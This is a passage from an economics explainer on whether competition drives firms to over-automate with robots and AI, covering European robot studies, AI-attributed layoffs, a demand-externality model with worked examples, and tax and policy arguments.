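Spanish firms without robots also did worse when their competitors used them. When robot users made half of an industry's sales, the other firms employed about 10% fewer people than they would have if no firm in the industry had used robots. If the effect is proportional, that is 2% for every 10 percentage points of sales made by robot users, close to the French estimate of 2.5%. The two studies measure exposure differently, so the match is only rough, but it is reassuring that two countries and two methods give similar results. Koch and colleagues also found that firms without robots were more likely to close as robots spread through their industry.

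Some of these losses were part of how Spanish industry became more efficient. In an earlier version of the paper, *Robots and firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2019) estimated that productivity would have doubled between 1990 and 2016 without robots, but it tripled. About a third of the gain from robots came from labour moving from firms without robots to firms with them. The 2020 version uses a stricter measure of productivity that also accounts for a firm's machinery and materials. On that measure, the gains are small and appear only in firms that export.

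American plants show a similar pattern. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, compared plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 with others in the same industry and labour market. Employment at the adopters rose by about 15% relative to the non-adopters, which lost jobs.

Comparing firms that adopt robots with competitors that don't can exaggerate how many jobs the adopters create. Suppose two plants each employ 100 people. One buys robots, takes customers from the other and hires five more workers, while the other lets ten go. The adopter's employment has grown by 15 percentage points relative to its competitor's, but the two plants together employ five fewer people. A study that reports only the relative gain could make robots appear to increase total employment when they reduce it.

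The robot studies support the claim that firms that don't automate can lose business to firms that do, but they give much less support to the claim that competition therefore leaves firms no choice. After five years in which robot buyers expanded, 99% of the French firms still hadn't bought a robot. Among the largest 1% of firms in each industry, 13% had bought one, compared with almost none of the smallest fifth. This fits the Cournot example, in which the saving was worth more to the firm with higher sales.

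The pattern may differ for AI, because a small firm can rent a model far more easily than it can buy a robot arm. The French and Spanish estimates are therefore better guides to the kind of harm a rival's automation can do than to the likely size of that harm with AI.

### Whether layoffs blamed on AI are real

A count of layoffs that employers attribute to AI would miss jobs lost directly to competition from automated firms. When French firms bought robots, the estimated job losses were at their competitors, which would probably have blamed weak orders if they had explained their layoffs to the press.

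Such a count can also be too high. The payments company Block made large cuts in February 2026, which became part of the debate over whether AI is replacing workers or giving companies a respectable reason for ordinary cost-cutting. Investors may prefer to hear that a company needs fewer people because its software has improved than that it hired too many or expects lower sales, which would give executives a financial reason to credit AI. Nina Huang, who co-wrote *Forced to Change?*, pointed to job cuts at Dell and Microsoft in the University of Miami article and complained that the stock market was rewarding them.

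An outsider can check a company's claim that AI has taken over its workers' tasks. If the claim is true, the company should be able to handle as many payments or support requests as before without moving the work to contractors or quietly hiring replacements. If its sales are also falling, the job cuts may have little to do with AI. Rehiring is informative only when the new staff do the old tasks. A company that dismisses support agents and hires engineers has changed its mix of staff without restoring the support jobs.

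Even a layoff that passes these checks may not result from competition. Salesforce's cuts to its support staff, for example, could have saved money whether or not any competitor had AI agents.

Broader data don't depend on companies' explanations, but they have other problems. In *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Huang (2025) compared US commuting zones, which are areas where people live and work, and found that employment and wages fell more in zones with higher AI adoption. This comparison doesn't measure the national effect, because firms in one zone may gain customers or workers from another, much as firms that adopt AI gain from their competitors.

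Huang estimated the national effect with a model of many regions that trade with one another. In the model, each additional firm per thousand that adopts AI changes the share of the population in work by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points, depending on how much money AI saves. The local evidence is therefore compatible with either a fall or a rise in national employment.

Estimates for whole economies still depend heavily on models like this. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) attributes this partly to how recently large-scale use of AI began and the time firms take to reorganize around it. The employer surveys that found little effect on employment have the same limitation.

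Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, who worry more than most economists about AI layoffs, wrote in March 2026 that displacement was still too small for the effects in their model to be visible. They suggest looking first at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. Banks are promising because regulators already require them to report a lot of information, which makes it easier to see which ones have adopted AI and how their revenue changed.

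### Separating rivalry from lower costs

None of these studies isolates automation that firms adopted because of their rivals and would not have adopted for the savings alone. A robot that helps a French manufacturer take customers from its competitors also cuts its costs, so the manufacturer might have bought the robot even without competitors. The experiments with information come closer, because every firm in them faces the same price and quality of AI. But a firm that learns a competitor has invested in AI also gets evidence that AI may be worth buying.

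A better test would use a change that affects what rivals can do but reveals nothing new about the technology. Suppose a court ruling or a union agreement stopped some firms from automating a task that software was already known to do well. If their competitors then automated less than similar firms elsewhere, learning about the technology or the cost of the software would not easily explain the difference. Researchers would have to record which tasks people stopped doing, since a firm can spend heavily on AI and still have its staff do the same work.

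## When every firm's automation shrinks the market they share

A firm that buys a robot takes customers from its rivals, but layoffs across an industry leave customers with less money to spend at any firm. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a model of this demand externality to test whether firms that foresee the damage will stop automating in time to prevent it.

### How the model works

N identical firms sell the same product, and each starts with one worker per task. Each firm then chooses a share α of its tasks to automate with AI, and each automated task displaces one worker. A task yields one unit of output whether a worker or AI does it, so automation doesn't change how much a firm produces.

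| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of firms | 7 |
| w | Wage per task | 1 |
| c | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
| s | Saving per automated task, w − c | 0.7 |
| k | Friction, or how quickly further tasks get harder to automate | 1 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on the firms' product | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that new jobs, benefits or other income replace | 0.3 |
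| ℓ | Sales that all the firms together lose per automated task, λ(1 − η)w | 0.35 |

Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and fitting AI into the business costs kα²/2 per task-position. Outside customers spend a fixed amount on the product, and the firms' owners spend nothing on it.

The price adjusts until buyers take everything the firms produce. All firms produce the same amount, so each collects an equal share of total spending. When one firm automates a task, the firms together lose ℓ in sales, but that firm loses only ℓ/N. If a firm automates a share α of its tasks and the average share across all firms is ᾱ, its profit per task-position changes by sα − ℓᾱ − kα²/2.

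Automating slightly more saves the firm s per task, but costs it ℓ/N in sales and kα in integration. It keeps automating until the costs catch up with the saving, which happens at α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms chose a common rate to maximize their combined profit, they would count all the lost sales and stop at (s − ℓ)/k, the cooperative optimum. (Either rate becomes 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range.)

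The higher rate is a dominant strategy, so firms that foresee the damage still automate. Rivals' automation reduces a firm's sales, but the firm suffers that loss whatever it does, so its gain from automating one more task stays the same. In the earlier Cournot example, by contrast, a rival's automation cut the gain from automating from 7.11 to 5.33.

### What happens with seven firms

The values in the table come from an illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Before automation, workers earn 1 per task-position. With seven firms, each automates 0.7 − 0.35/7 = 65% of its tasks. The cooperative optimum is 0.7 − 0.35 = 35% for any number of firms. The next table shows how the outcome changes with the number of firms.

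| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Profit gain per task-position | Workers' income per task-position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 | 0.755 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 | 0.633 |
| 7 | 65% | 0.016 | 0.545 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 0.510 |

A single firm stops automating at 35% because it bears all the lost sales. Seven competing firms go on to 65% and lose about three-quarters of what they could have gained. With very many firms, each ignores the lost sales, and automation leaves profits unchanged. This is a weak argument for monopoly because firms in this model can't produce less in order to charge more, which is the usual complaint against monopolists.

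Owners and workers both do worse at 65% than at 35%, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the difference a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that isn't somebody else's gain. Workers lose far more, with incomes 28% lower at 65% than at 35%. Profits are about 4.5% lower if outside customers spend 10 in total, as in the paper's illustration, and each firm has one task-position.

At 35% automation, owners are still slightly better off than with no automation, but workers have lost almost half their income and would prefer none. In this example, a planner who counted a dollar of workers' income as worth even half a dollar of profit would ban automation. That result depends on the assumption that automation produces no extra goods.

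### When the firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Without friction (k = 0), a firm automates either everything or nothing. If AI costs 0.8 per task instead of 0.3, it saves only 0.2, and the firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma. A firm that automates alone gains 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 per task-position. If all seven automate, each loses 0.15, but a firm that holds out while the other six automate loses 0.30.

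In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* (2026), the writer John Ganz argued that the model restates Marx's claim that competition coerces firms into undermining the system they depend on.

But the dilemma arises only when the saving per task is smaller than the lost sales per task (s < ℓ). At the original AI cost of 0.3, frictionless automation saves 0.7 per task and loses 0.35 in sales. All seven firms automate everything and every worker loses their job. Each firm's profit rises by 0.35 per task-position, so this isn't over-automation by the standard of the firms' combined profit.

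Very cheap AI tends to end the firms' dilemma, because lost sales per task can't exceed the wage, and the saving approaches the wage as the cost of AI approaches zero. Easier integration has a similar effect. If k fell from 1 to 0.35 in the seven-firm example, full automation would maximize combined profit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this and conclude that once AI replaces most labour, the remaining problem is who gets the income.

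### Why more productive AI widens the gap

Cheaper AI raises firms' actual automation rate and the cooperative optimum by the same amount, as long as neither has reached 0% or 100%. AI that produces more per task gives each firm an additional reason to automate, because the firm can increase its output and take a larger share of customers' spending. Because every firm does this, none ends up with a larger share, which is known as the Red Queen effect.

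If AI produces 20% more per task than a worker does, and outside spending is as assumed earlier, the model's formula implies that the seven firms automate about 89% of their tasks instead of 65%. Their profit per task-position is then about 0.08 lower than before automation. The cooperative optimum stays at 35% because total spending depends on workers' income, not on how much the firms produce.

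However, the firms now produce almost 18% more and sell it at a lower price, which benefits customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that measuring surplus in money understates what people gain from more productive AI, and say they are not claiming that such AI reduces welfare overall.

### Why an agreement among some firms falls short

If four of the seven firms agreed to maximize their joint profit, they would count four-sevenths of the lost sales instead of one-seventh. They would automate 50% of their tasks, while the other three would stay at 65%. Each member would gain 0.028 per task-position, compared with 0.016 without an agreement, and the outsiders would gain 0.046.

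A member would therefore do better by leaving, since it would get 0.031 even after the remaining three had adjusted their plans. Larger agreements are more tempting to leave. With all seven firms in, each gains 0.061, but a firm that left while the other six stayed would get 0.091. An agreement between two firms can hold, but they would cut their automation only from 65% to 60%.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms would struggle to enforce a contract limiting automation, because they can't easily observe how much their rivals automate. They also doubt that the threat of later punishment would keep firms to an agreement, because automation is expensive to reverse and punishment can't undo the original breach. This second argument is weaker for AI subscriptions, which are easy to cancel.

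### What falling wages and new firms change

Displaced workers look for other jobs, which can push wages down and make labor cheaper relative to AI. Suppose the wage in the example fell from 1 to 0.6 while AI still cost 0.3. The seven firms would automate 27% of their tasks, compared with a cooperative optimum of 9%. The gap between the two would shrink from 30 percentage points to 18.

Automation would stop completely only if the wage fell to about 0.32, barely above the cost of AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this remedy "Pyrrhic", since it saves jobs by making them pay almost nothing. Minimum wages and the cost of living would normally keep wages from falling that far.

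Low profits might also drive some firms out until the rest had a reason not to automate. In the model, new firms enter as long as they can recover a fixed entry cost, and in the frictionless version this sometimes stops automation. Suppose three firms each earn 3.33 without automating, and a fourth could enter for 2.2. If none of the four automated, each would earn 2.5, enough for the fourth to enter. But with four firms, automating becomes the dominant strategy and each earns only 2.0, so the fourth stays out and the three incumbents keep their staff and their high profits.

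With friction, this barrier disappears. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested a wide range of cases in which lost sales per task exceed the saving. In more than 94% of them, enough firms entered for automation to begin, even though the firms' combined profit would have been highest with no automation.

### Where the savings go

A firm's savings from automation become someone's income, but in the baseline none of that income returns as sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider owners who spend part of their profits on the product. Without friction, total sales stop falling if owners spend at least a share ℓ/s of their profits. In the seven-firm example, that share is half, the same as the share workers spend. If the lost sales per task (ℓ) exceed the saving (s), no share is enough.

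With friction at its original level, having owners spend half their profits on the product lowers the automation rate only from 65% to about 61%, still far above 35%. The gap barely shrinks even when owners spend as freely as workers, because firms also pay for AI and its integration, and that money leaves the market for good.

At a rate of 65%, those payments come to 0.41 per task-position, while the lost sales come to 0.23. If the AI developers and engineers who receive the money spent half of it on the firms' product, they would replace almost nine-tenths of the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that data centres and energy projects create well-paid jobs, which would raise η for displaced workers who get them. But many people who earn money from AI never lost a job to it, and their spending also adds to demand.

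Owners may not buy what displaced workers used to buy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that rich people mostly save extra income or spend it on luxuries and financial assets. A company that makes cheap furniture can't switch to building yachts within a year, so its sales fall even if total spending doesn't. This argument is convincing about why some industries would suffer, but weaker about the whole economy, because companies that make luxuries also hire people.

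Savings can also pay for new factories and equipment, or they can bid up the price of existing shares. In economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's model of this effect, the economy grows by 11.7% or 2.2% a year, depending on how saving responds to automation, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). Households that live hand to mouth suffer large losses in the model, so strong growth wouldn't necessarily help people who lost their wages.

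### Whether central banks and governments could restore demand

The most serious objection is that lower interest rates can restore the lost spending. Automation moves income from workers to owners, who save a larger share of it. The extra savings push interest rates down, so other people and firms borrow and spend more. If rates can fall far enough, total spending recovers. Other firms then gain the sales that one firm loses, and the demand externality is no reason to discourage automation.

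Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that this is correct in an economy without frictions. They argue that the externality they describe exists when interest rates are already near zero and can't fall much further, or when displaced workers can't borrow against future earnings. The first case supports their model directly. The second harms displaced workers, but total sales need not fall if lower rates lead enough other people to spend more.

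Central banks may therefore determine whether the layoff trap exists. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) find that automation can cause a slump by reducing workers' share of income, and that a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates. But AI worsens the trade-off between inflation and employment in the short run, so the central bank may have to accept more inflation to protect jobs.

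Investment in AI first raises the natural interest rate, the rate consistent with full employment, according to The Jackpot's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, which summarizes the same research. Later, weak spending by workers lowers it. If it falls below zero, the central bank can't cut its own rate far enough to match, and output and employment stay low. An investment boom today is therefore poor evidence that demand will hold up once investment slows.

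*Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, Bank of Canada, 2026) models an economy in which prices adjust slowly and employers rarely cut wages. In the model, automation and augmentation both reduce the demand for labour in the short run, which can lead to unemployment. So firms that use AI only to help their staff may not avoid the problem, at least at first.

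Governments can also replace lost spending, but the effect depends on how they do it. If a government sends everyone a fixed payment, sales rise by the same amount whatever firms do, so firms automate as much as before. If a central bank or government reliably offsets most of each fall in spending, ℓ shrinks. Suppose policy restores 80% of the lost sales in the seven-firm example. The firms then automate 69% of their tasks, slightly more than before, but automation does less harm, so the cooperative optimum rises to 63% and almost all the over-automation disappears.

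### Whether one closed sector is a fair model

In the example, workers spend half their income on their own industry's product. That share is unrealistic for a single industry, though it might fit all mass-market goods taken together. Laid-off software engineers in Bengaluru, for example, don't buy much outsourced software. If workers spent 2% of their income on their industry's product, the gap between the actual automation rate and the cooperative optimum would fall from 30 percentage points to 1.2.

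The displaced engineers would still spend less on food, rent and clothes, so the harm would fall on other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore argue that looking at a single sector understates the problem. They are right that lost sales still count when other industries bear them. But if India's IT suppliers all agreed to limit automation, most of the benefit would go to shopkeepers, who are outside the agreement. The model then no longer shows that an industry's own firms would gain much from joint restraint.

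A model of the whole economy has to include where displaced workers go and what happens to everyone's savings. Bayraktar's *The Demand Externality of Automation* attempts this by modeling households that differ in skill and wealth and can't fully insure against losing income. Wages and investment returns adjust until supply equals demand. Bayraktar calls the paper "deliberately two-sided" because automation raises productivity but also reduces paid work and shifts income and ownership.

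### What if displaced workers end up better paid?

If displaced workers moved into jobs that paid more than their old ones, η would exceed 1 and automation would increase sales. Each firm would get only a small part of that increase, so competing firms would automate too little. The table changes only η from the seven-firm example.

| Lost wages replaced (η) | What the seven firms automate | Cooperative optimum |
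|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 20% |
| 30% | 65% | 35% |
| 70% | 68% | 55% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 120% | 71% | 80% |

The firms' behaviour hardly changes from row to row, while the cooperative optimum rises from 20% to 80%. Even an exact measure of how much the firms automate therefore wouldn't show whether they automate too much, because that depends mainly on what happens to the workers afterwards.

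Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider values below 1 much more likely, because studies of past layoffs find that displaced workers lose a lot of income for a long time. But those studies follow the people who lost their jobs, while firms' sales depend on total wages. If a laid-off clerk ends up earning 30% less while a young electrician gets a better job wiring data centres, total wages may recover even though the clerk's pay never does.

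New kinds of work have helped wages recover in the past. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks, and a reinstatement effect, in which people get new tasks that they do better than machines. It attributes the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. That trend supports a value below 1, although it predates today's AI. An AI that can also learn the new tasks would weaken reinstatement further.

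### How much of the loss is real

When the seven firms go from 35% automation to 65%, owners lose 0.045 per task-position and workers lose 0.21. The model counts the whole 0.255 as a loss, but 0.105 of it is a transfer from the firms to their customers, who pay that much less for the same output. Some of those customers are the workers themselves.

The remaining 0.15 could be a real loss. To get from 35% to 65%, the firms spend 0.24 on AI and integration. This frees labour that was worth 0.30. If displaced workers recover 30% of their wages by doing other work of equal value, society gets back only 0.09 of that labour, which is 0.15 less than the firms spent. Most of the freed labour goes unused. If all the displaced workers found work as productive as their old jobs, the same step would produce a net gain of 0.06.

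So the real waste in this example is unemployment. The fall in the firms' sales wastes nothing by itself, because prices in the model always drop until every unit sells. In an actual slump, prices fall slowly, unsold goods pile up and firms cut production. That lost output is the worst damage from a demand shortage, and the baseline model leaves it out. A version with slow-moving prices might therefore show a larger real loss, but only if central banks failed to prevent the slump.

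The assumption of fixed output also looks strange next to other forecasts. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, yet the economy grows by 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, but total labour income would return to its old level once output had risen by a third, which takes about two years at 15% growth. Firms could then have plenty of customers while millions of people were out of work.

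### Whether anyone could see it happening

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs. They argue that this pattern would be hard to explain without the demand externality, because technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. But in the earlier Cournot example, layoffs came with lower profits even without the externality, because the two automated firms were competing for the same customers.

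The two explanations differ in whose sales fall. If competition is squeezing profits, an automated firm should do worse even when its customers have secure jobs elsewhere. If the demand externality is the cause, sales should fall most where customers have lost wages, including at shops and restaurants that haven't automated anything. Local sales in a town that depends on a call centre would therefore be better evidence of the externality than the call-centre company's accounts.

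Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas open their paper with Block's layoffs of nearly half its staff. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. The economist Claudia Sahm disagreed in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* (2026), writing that Block had other options and isn't representative of the tens of millions of US businesses.

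Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't think the effect is visible yet, and call it a "structural vulnerability". They concede that the effect "may remain too small to detect" if displaced workers find new income as fast as firms automate.

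## Other reasons firms may automate too much or too little

The demand externality disappears when a firm has no rivals, but several other arguments that firms automate too much still apply. Firms may also automate too little, mostly because they ignore what their customers and other firms would gain. The benchmark in most of these arguments is efficiency, which counts everyone's gains and losses, including those of workers and customers.

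### Displaced workers who can't borrow

When software takes over a clerk's tasks, the clerk's income usually drops at once, then partly recovers over several years of retraining and changing occupation. Borrowing against that later income would spread the loss over a long period, but many clerks can't borrow enough, so they have to cut their spending sharply in the first few years.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, show that automation can be too fast when displaced workers have trouble borrowing. At a market interest rate of 5%, a firm treats $100 now as equal to $105 next year, but a displaced worker who is behind on the rent might give up $150 next year to get $100 now. Slower automation would keep these workers' wages up in the years when they most need the money, but firms have no reason to count that benefit. The model uses a single firm to represent all producers,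 so the result does not depend on rivalry between firms.

Beraja and Zorzi fitted the model to US data, including changes in wages since 1980. Without intervention, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years, compared with 22 years at the most efficient pace. A government could achieve that pace with a tax on investment in automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 6.5% over a decade and then falls gradually to zero.

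Workers in automated occupations would gain the equivalent of a 0.80% rise in consumption. Other workers would lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. The overall gain to society is modest, but the welfare gap between the two groups of workers would shrink by more than half. The calculation does not count redistribution itself as a benefit.

Beraja and Zorzi accept that giving displaced workers money would address the problem more directly, but they estimate that matching the tax's benefits this way would cost about $19,000 per worker in the automated occupations, or $1.1 trillion in all. The existing US program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade would cost $27.6 billion on the same long-run basis. Many governments subsidize investment and could also slow automation by temporarily reducing those subsidies, so Beraja and Zorzi don't conclude that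 automation should face a tax overall.

The argument may be weaker for AI than for robots, because AI that works with language tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily. Faster change would strengthen it, since slowing automation did more good in Beraja and Zorzi's experiments when the wages of the two groups diverged faster than they did historically.

### Automation that saves very little

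A firm that starts with the tasks that are most profitable to automate will keep going until automating the next one would save it almost nothing. Automating the last tasks adds little to productivity but can displace as many workers as automating the first. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation".

Suppose a worker costs a firm $100 a day. Of that, $30 goes to taxes and $70 to the worker, who would have done the job for $60. A machine can do the same work for $95, including $5 in tax, so switching saves the firm $5. If the worker finds no other job, the worker is $10 worse off and the government collects $25 less, so the firm's $5 saving costs other people $35.

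The result changes if the worker soon finds another job that is worth $100 a day. The worker and the government then lose nothing, the firm still saves $5, and the government collects another $5 from the machine. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* raises this objection about self-checkout machines, noting that displaced cashiers can do other productive work. Automation that saves the firm little is therefore harmful only when something keeps employment too low. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that high taxes on labour and imperfections in the job market keep it too low in the United States.

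So-so automation is also hard to identify in advance. Lawrence Katz, commenting on Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, gave the example of self-driving trucks. They might at first displace long-haul drivers for a small saving, but later make transport cheap enough to create new markets for fresh food and more work in local delivery.

### Why well-paid jobs attract automation

Some workers earn more than they could in any other job, perhaps because they have a strong union. Economists call the difference a rent. Balmaceda (2025), in *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Market Power*, cites a 2024 finding by Acemoglu and Restrepo that firms concentrate automation in jobs with high rents, which makes workers' losses larger.

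Suppose a port pays a crane driver $100 a day, and the driver's next best job would pay $70 for work worth $70. Replacing the driver with a machine that costs $90 a day saves the port $10, but the driver loses $30. The net loss of $20 is waste, because the port spends $90 to free labour worth only $70 elsewhere. The port would make the same choice even if it had no competitors.

Firms may choose technology to weaken their workers' bargaining position. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that when workers have market power, firms favour innovations that make workers easier to replace, even when this reduces efficiency somewhat.

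But the port and the driver would both do better by agreeing on a wage of $85. The port would save $15 instead of $10, and the driver would still earn $15 more than elsewhere. The waste occurs only if they can't agree, for instance because the union won't cut everyone's pay to save a few jobs, or because the driver doesn't trust the port to keep its promise not to buy the machine. High pay may also reflect a rare skill that other employers would pay for, rather than a rent. In that case, automating the job frees a valuable skill for use elsewhere.

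### Taxes on labour and machines

US taxes may lead a firm to replace a worker with a machine even when the worker would cost less without taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that taxes took 25.5% to 33.5% of labour income in the 2010s, but only about 10% of the income from equipment and software. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000 and fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the decline came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

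By one calculation, the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, and adopting them would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.0%.

A 2025 law cut taxes on machines further by permanently letting firms deduct the full cost of equipment and software at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that the law lowered the share of a new investment's return that companies pay in tax from 10.8% to 3.3% for equipment and from 20.2% to 1.8% for ready-made software. (These estimates use a different method from the earlier series, so the two aren't exactly comparable.) But the same analysis projects that business investment will rise by only about 1.4%. A firm that rents an AI model can usually deduct the monthly fee just as it deducts wages, so the new rule mainly helps firms that own the servers.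 It encourages other firms to automate only if it makes AI cheaper to rent.

Economists disagree most about how much people's saving responds to taxes. If taxing capital leads people to save and invest much less, the best rate is low. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that capital grows by 0.65% when the share of its return that investors keep after tax rises by 1%. Eric Zwick, another commentator on the paper, cited estimates of 6% to 14%. Robert Hall suggested that if the response were unlimited, the best tax on capital would be around 10%, the rate the United States charged on equipment and software in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that the evidence doesn't support an unlimited response, and Restrepo said that the gains in employment and welfare remained when the response was larger than the paper assumed.

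Foreign competition complicates efforts to discourage automation. Katz pointed to French research which found that automation raised employment in industries that faced international competition, but not in others. A country that discouraged automation while others did not could lose jobs in those industries.

### Steering technology towards labour

Governments can also try to influence which technologies people develop. *Distorted Innovation* (2023) compares antibiotics with dietary supplements. Both innovations reached billions of people, but most would agree that antibiotics did far more good. For AI, Korinek and Stiglitz contrast navigation systems, which let people who don't know a city work as drivers, with self-driving cars, which may replace drivers.

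In their basic model, firms choose the technology that produces the most, and no other choice would make everyone better off. Their planner chooses differently only because it aims to help poorer people and can't give them money directly. Automation in this model is therefore efficient but excessive by a standard of fairness. This result again doesn't require rivalry between firms, since one firm represents the whole economy.

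Better machines can sometimes raise workers' pay more than making the workers themselves more productive. If firms need labour and machines in fairly fixed proportions, better machines make workers scarcer and push wages up, while more productive workers would let firms employ fewer people.

The 2026 version of Korinek and Stiglitz's paper finds that steering is worth more where the safety net is weak. As technology makes labour less valuable, the value of steering rises at first, but past a certain point it falls and redistribution works better. Steering is therefore more useful while human work still pays reasonably well than it would be if AI did nearly everything.

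A government would also have to predict which technologies help workers, and even Korinek and Stiglitz's own example, a navigation system, has mixed effects. It opens driving jobs to newcomers, but it also takes away the advantage of drivers who spent years learning the streets.

### When employers have power over wages

Employers can often pay people less than their work is worth, because workers care about things besides pay and won't leave over a small difference. Balmaceda finds that employers with more of this power automate fewer jobs, because replacing a lower-paid worker saves less, but they still automate more than is efficient.

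An example shows how both can be true. A worker produces $100 a day and earns $70, but would accept $50 because the job is close to home. The employer doesn't know that and pays everyone the same. A machine that does the work for $65 would earn the firm $35 a day instead of $30, so the firm automates. It gains $5, and the worker loses the $20 they earned above what they would have accepted. If the employer had enough power to pay only $60, it would earn $40 from the worker and would not buy the machine.

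In Balmaceda's model, generative AI augments workers. Firms use it efficiently in the jobs they don't automate, but once a machine takes over a job, there is no worker for AI to help. Too much automation therefore leads to too little augmentation. A tax could bring automation down to the efficient level, but it would lower the wages of workers who keep their jobs and distort the use of AI.

The evidence for the first part of the argument is suggestive. Across 722 US local labour markets, a one-standard-deviation rise in the concentration of job vacancies among employers was associated with a 5 to 7.5 percentage point lower chance of having a company that installs robots. Balmaceda found a similar relationship across countries, but it was no longer statistically significant after accounting for income per head. Neither comparison covers generative AI or tests whether automation exceeds the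 efficient level.

### Gains that firms don't count

Customers gain when automation lowers prices, but a firm counts only its own profit. In the earlier Cournot example, a firm alone in the market would earn $7 million a year more by automating, before subtracting the annual cost of automation. It would also lower its price from $7 to $6, which would be worth another $3.5 million a year to customers. If automation cost $8 million a year, the firm would not automate, even though automating would make the firm and its customers $2.5 million a year better off in total.

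Counting workers' losses could reverse that conclusion. If the firm's unit costs were all wages, its payroll would fall by $4 million, so displaced workers would have to recover at least $1.5 million elsewhere for automation to produce a net gain. Competition can also lead firms to automate too much, as with the second firm in the Cournot example.

People who develop new technology also capture only part of its value, because others can imitate it. In the discussion of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, James Poterba suggested that low taxes on software might partly make up for software being hard to patent. He added that investment in equipment may help new technology spread. He had no figures for either effect, but both would weaken the case for taxing machines more heavily.

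### The cost of fitting AI to each business

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* examines the cost of adapting a general AI system to a particular business. Its example is a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. They spend about 6% of their time checking food quality, so a computer vision system could save roughly $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost.

The underlying research covered 414 tasks that computer vision could do, with wage data from 2022. Automating was cheaper than employing people for tasks that accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for such work. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision tasks. If suppliers instead served whole industries at competitive prices, the share could reach 88%.

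If a system costs more than it saves, it makes sense for the bakers to keep checking the bread. There is too little automation when a hundred bakeries could share one system profitably but none can afford it alone. A supplier could solve this by selling to all of them, but a supplier with no competitors might charge more than the smallest bakeries can pay. The 23% figure predates today's general-purpose models, although connecting one to a bakery's equipment still costs money.

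In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) model an economy in which these fixed costs favour large firms. They find that a subsidy worth about 3% of AI users' revenue would maximize welfare. With a larger subsidy, the harm from higher markups over cost would outweigh the benefit of higher productivity.

The subsidy differs from Beraja and Zorzi's tax of 5% to 6.5% because the two models address different problems. Firooz and colleagues focus on the market power of firms and AI suppliers, while Beraja and Zorzi focus on displaced workers who can't borrow. One rate can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other, since the subsidy applies to revenue and the tax to investment.

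### Learning from other firms' trials

Firms may wait for others to test AI first, as in the model that Hoppe describes, because they can copy whatever works. Suppose a trial costs $100,000 and has a one-in-five chance of finding a method worth $200,000 to each of ten firms. No firm runs the trial because its own expected gain is only $40,000, even though the expected gain for all ten together is $400,000.

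Firms that don't compete with each other can also delay automating. Ten hospitals in different cities, for example, could each wait for another to go first. Rivalry might speed up automation if the first firm to succeed could win customers before the others copied it. Waiting is also less of a problem when an AI supplier pays for trials, because the supplier can use what it learns to sell to other firms.

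### What a firm without rivals would do

None of these arguments requires firms to compete for customers. The table compares what each implies.

| Argument | Needs competition? | Who loses? | Remedy implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Too much:** displaced workers can't borrow | No | Displaced workers, mainly in the first years | Slow automation temporarily or support their incomes |
| **Too much:** automation saves little while employment is too low | No | Displaced workers and taxpayers | Lower taxes on labour or discourage low-saving automation |
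| **Too much:** firms target jobs with high rents | No | Workers who earn more than they could elsewhere | Wage deals that preserve jobs, or limits on automating them |
| **Too much:** taxes are lower on machines than on labour | No | Displaced workers and taxpayers | Tax labour less and machines more |
| **Too much:** technology reduces demand for labour | No | Poorer workers | Steer innovation or redistribute income |
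| **Too much:** employers have power over wages | No, weak competition for workers causes it | Workers who valued the jobs they lose | Tax automation, at some cost to wages and the use of AI |
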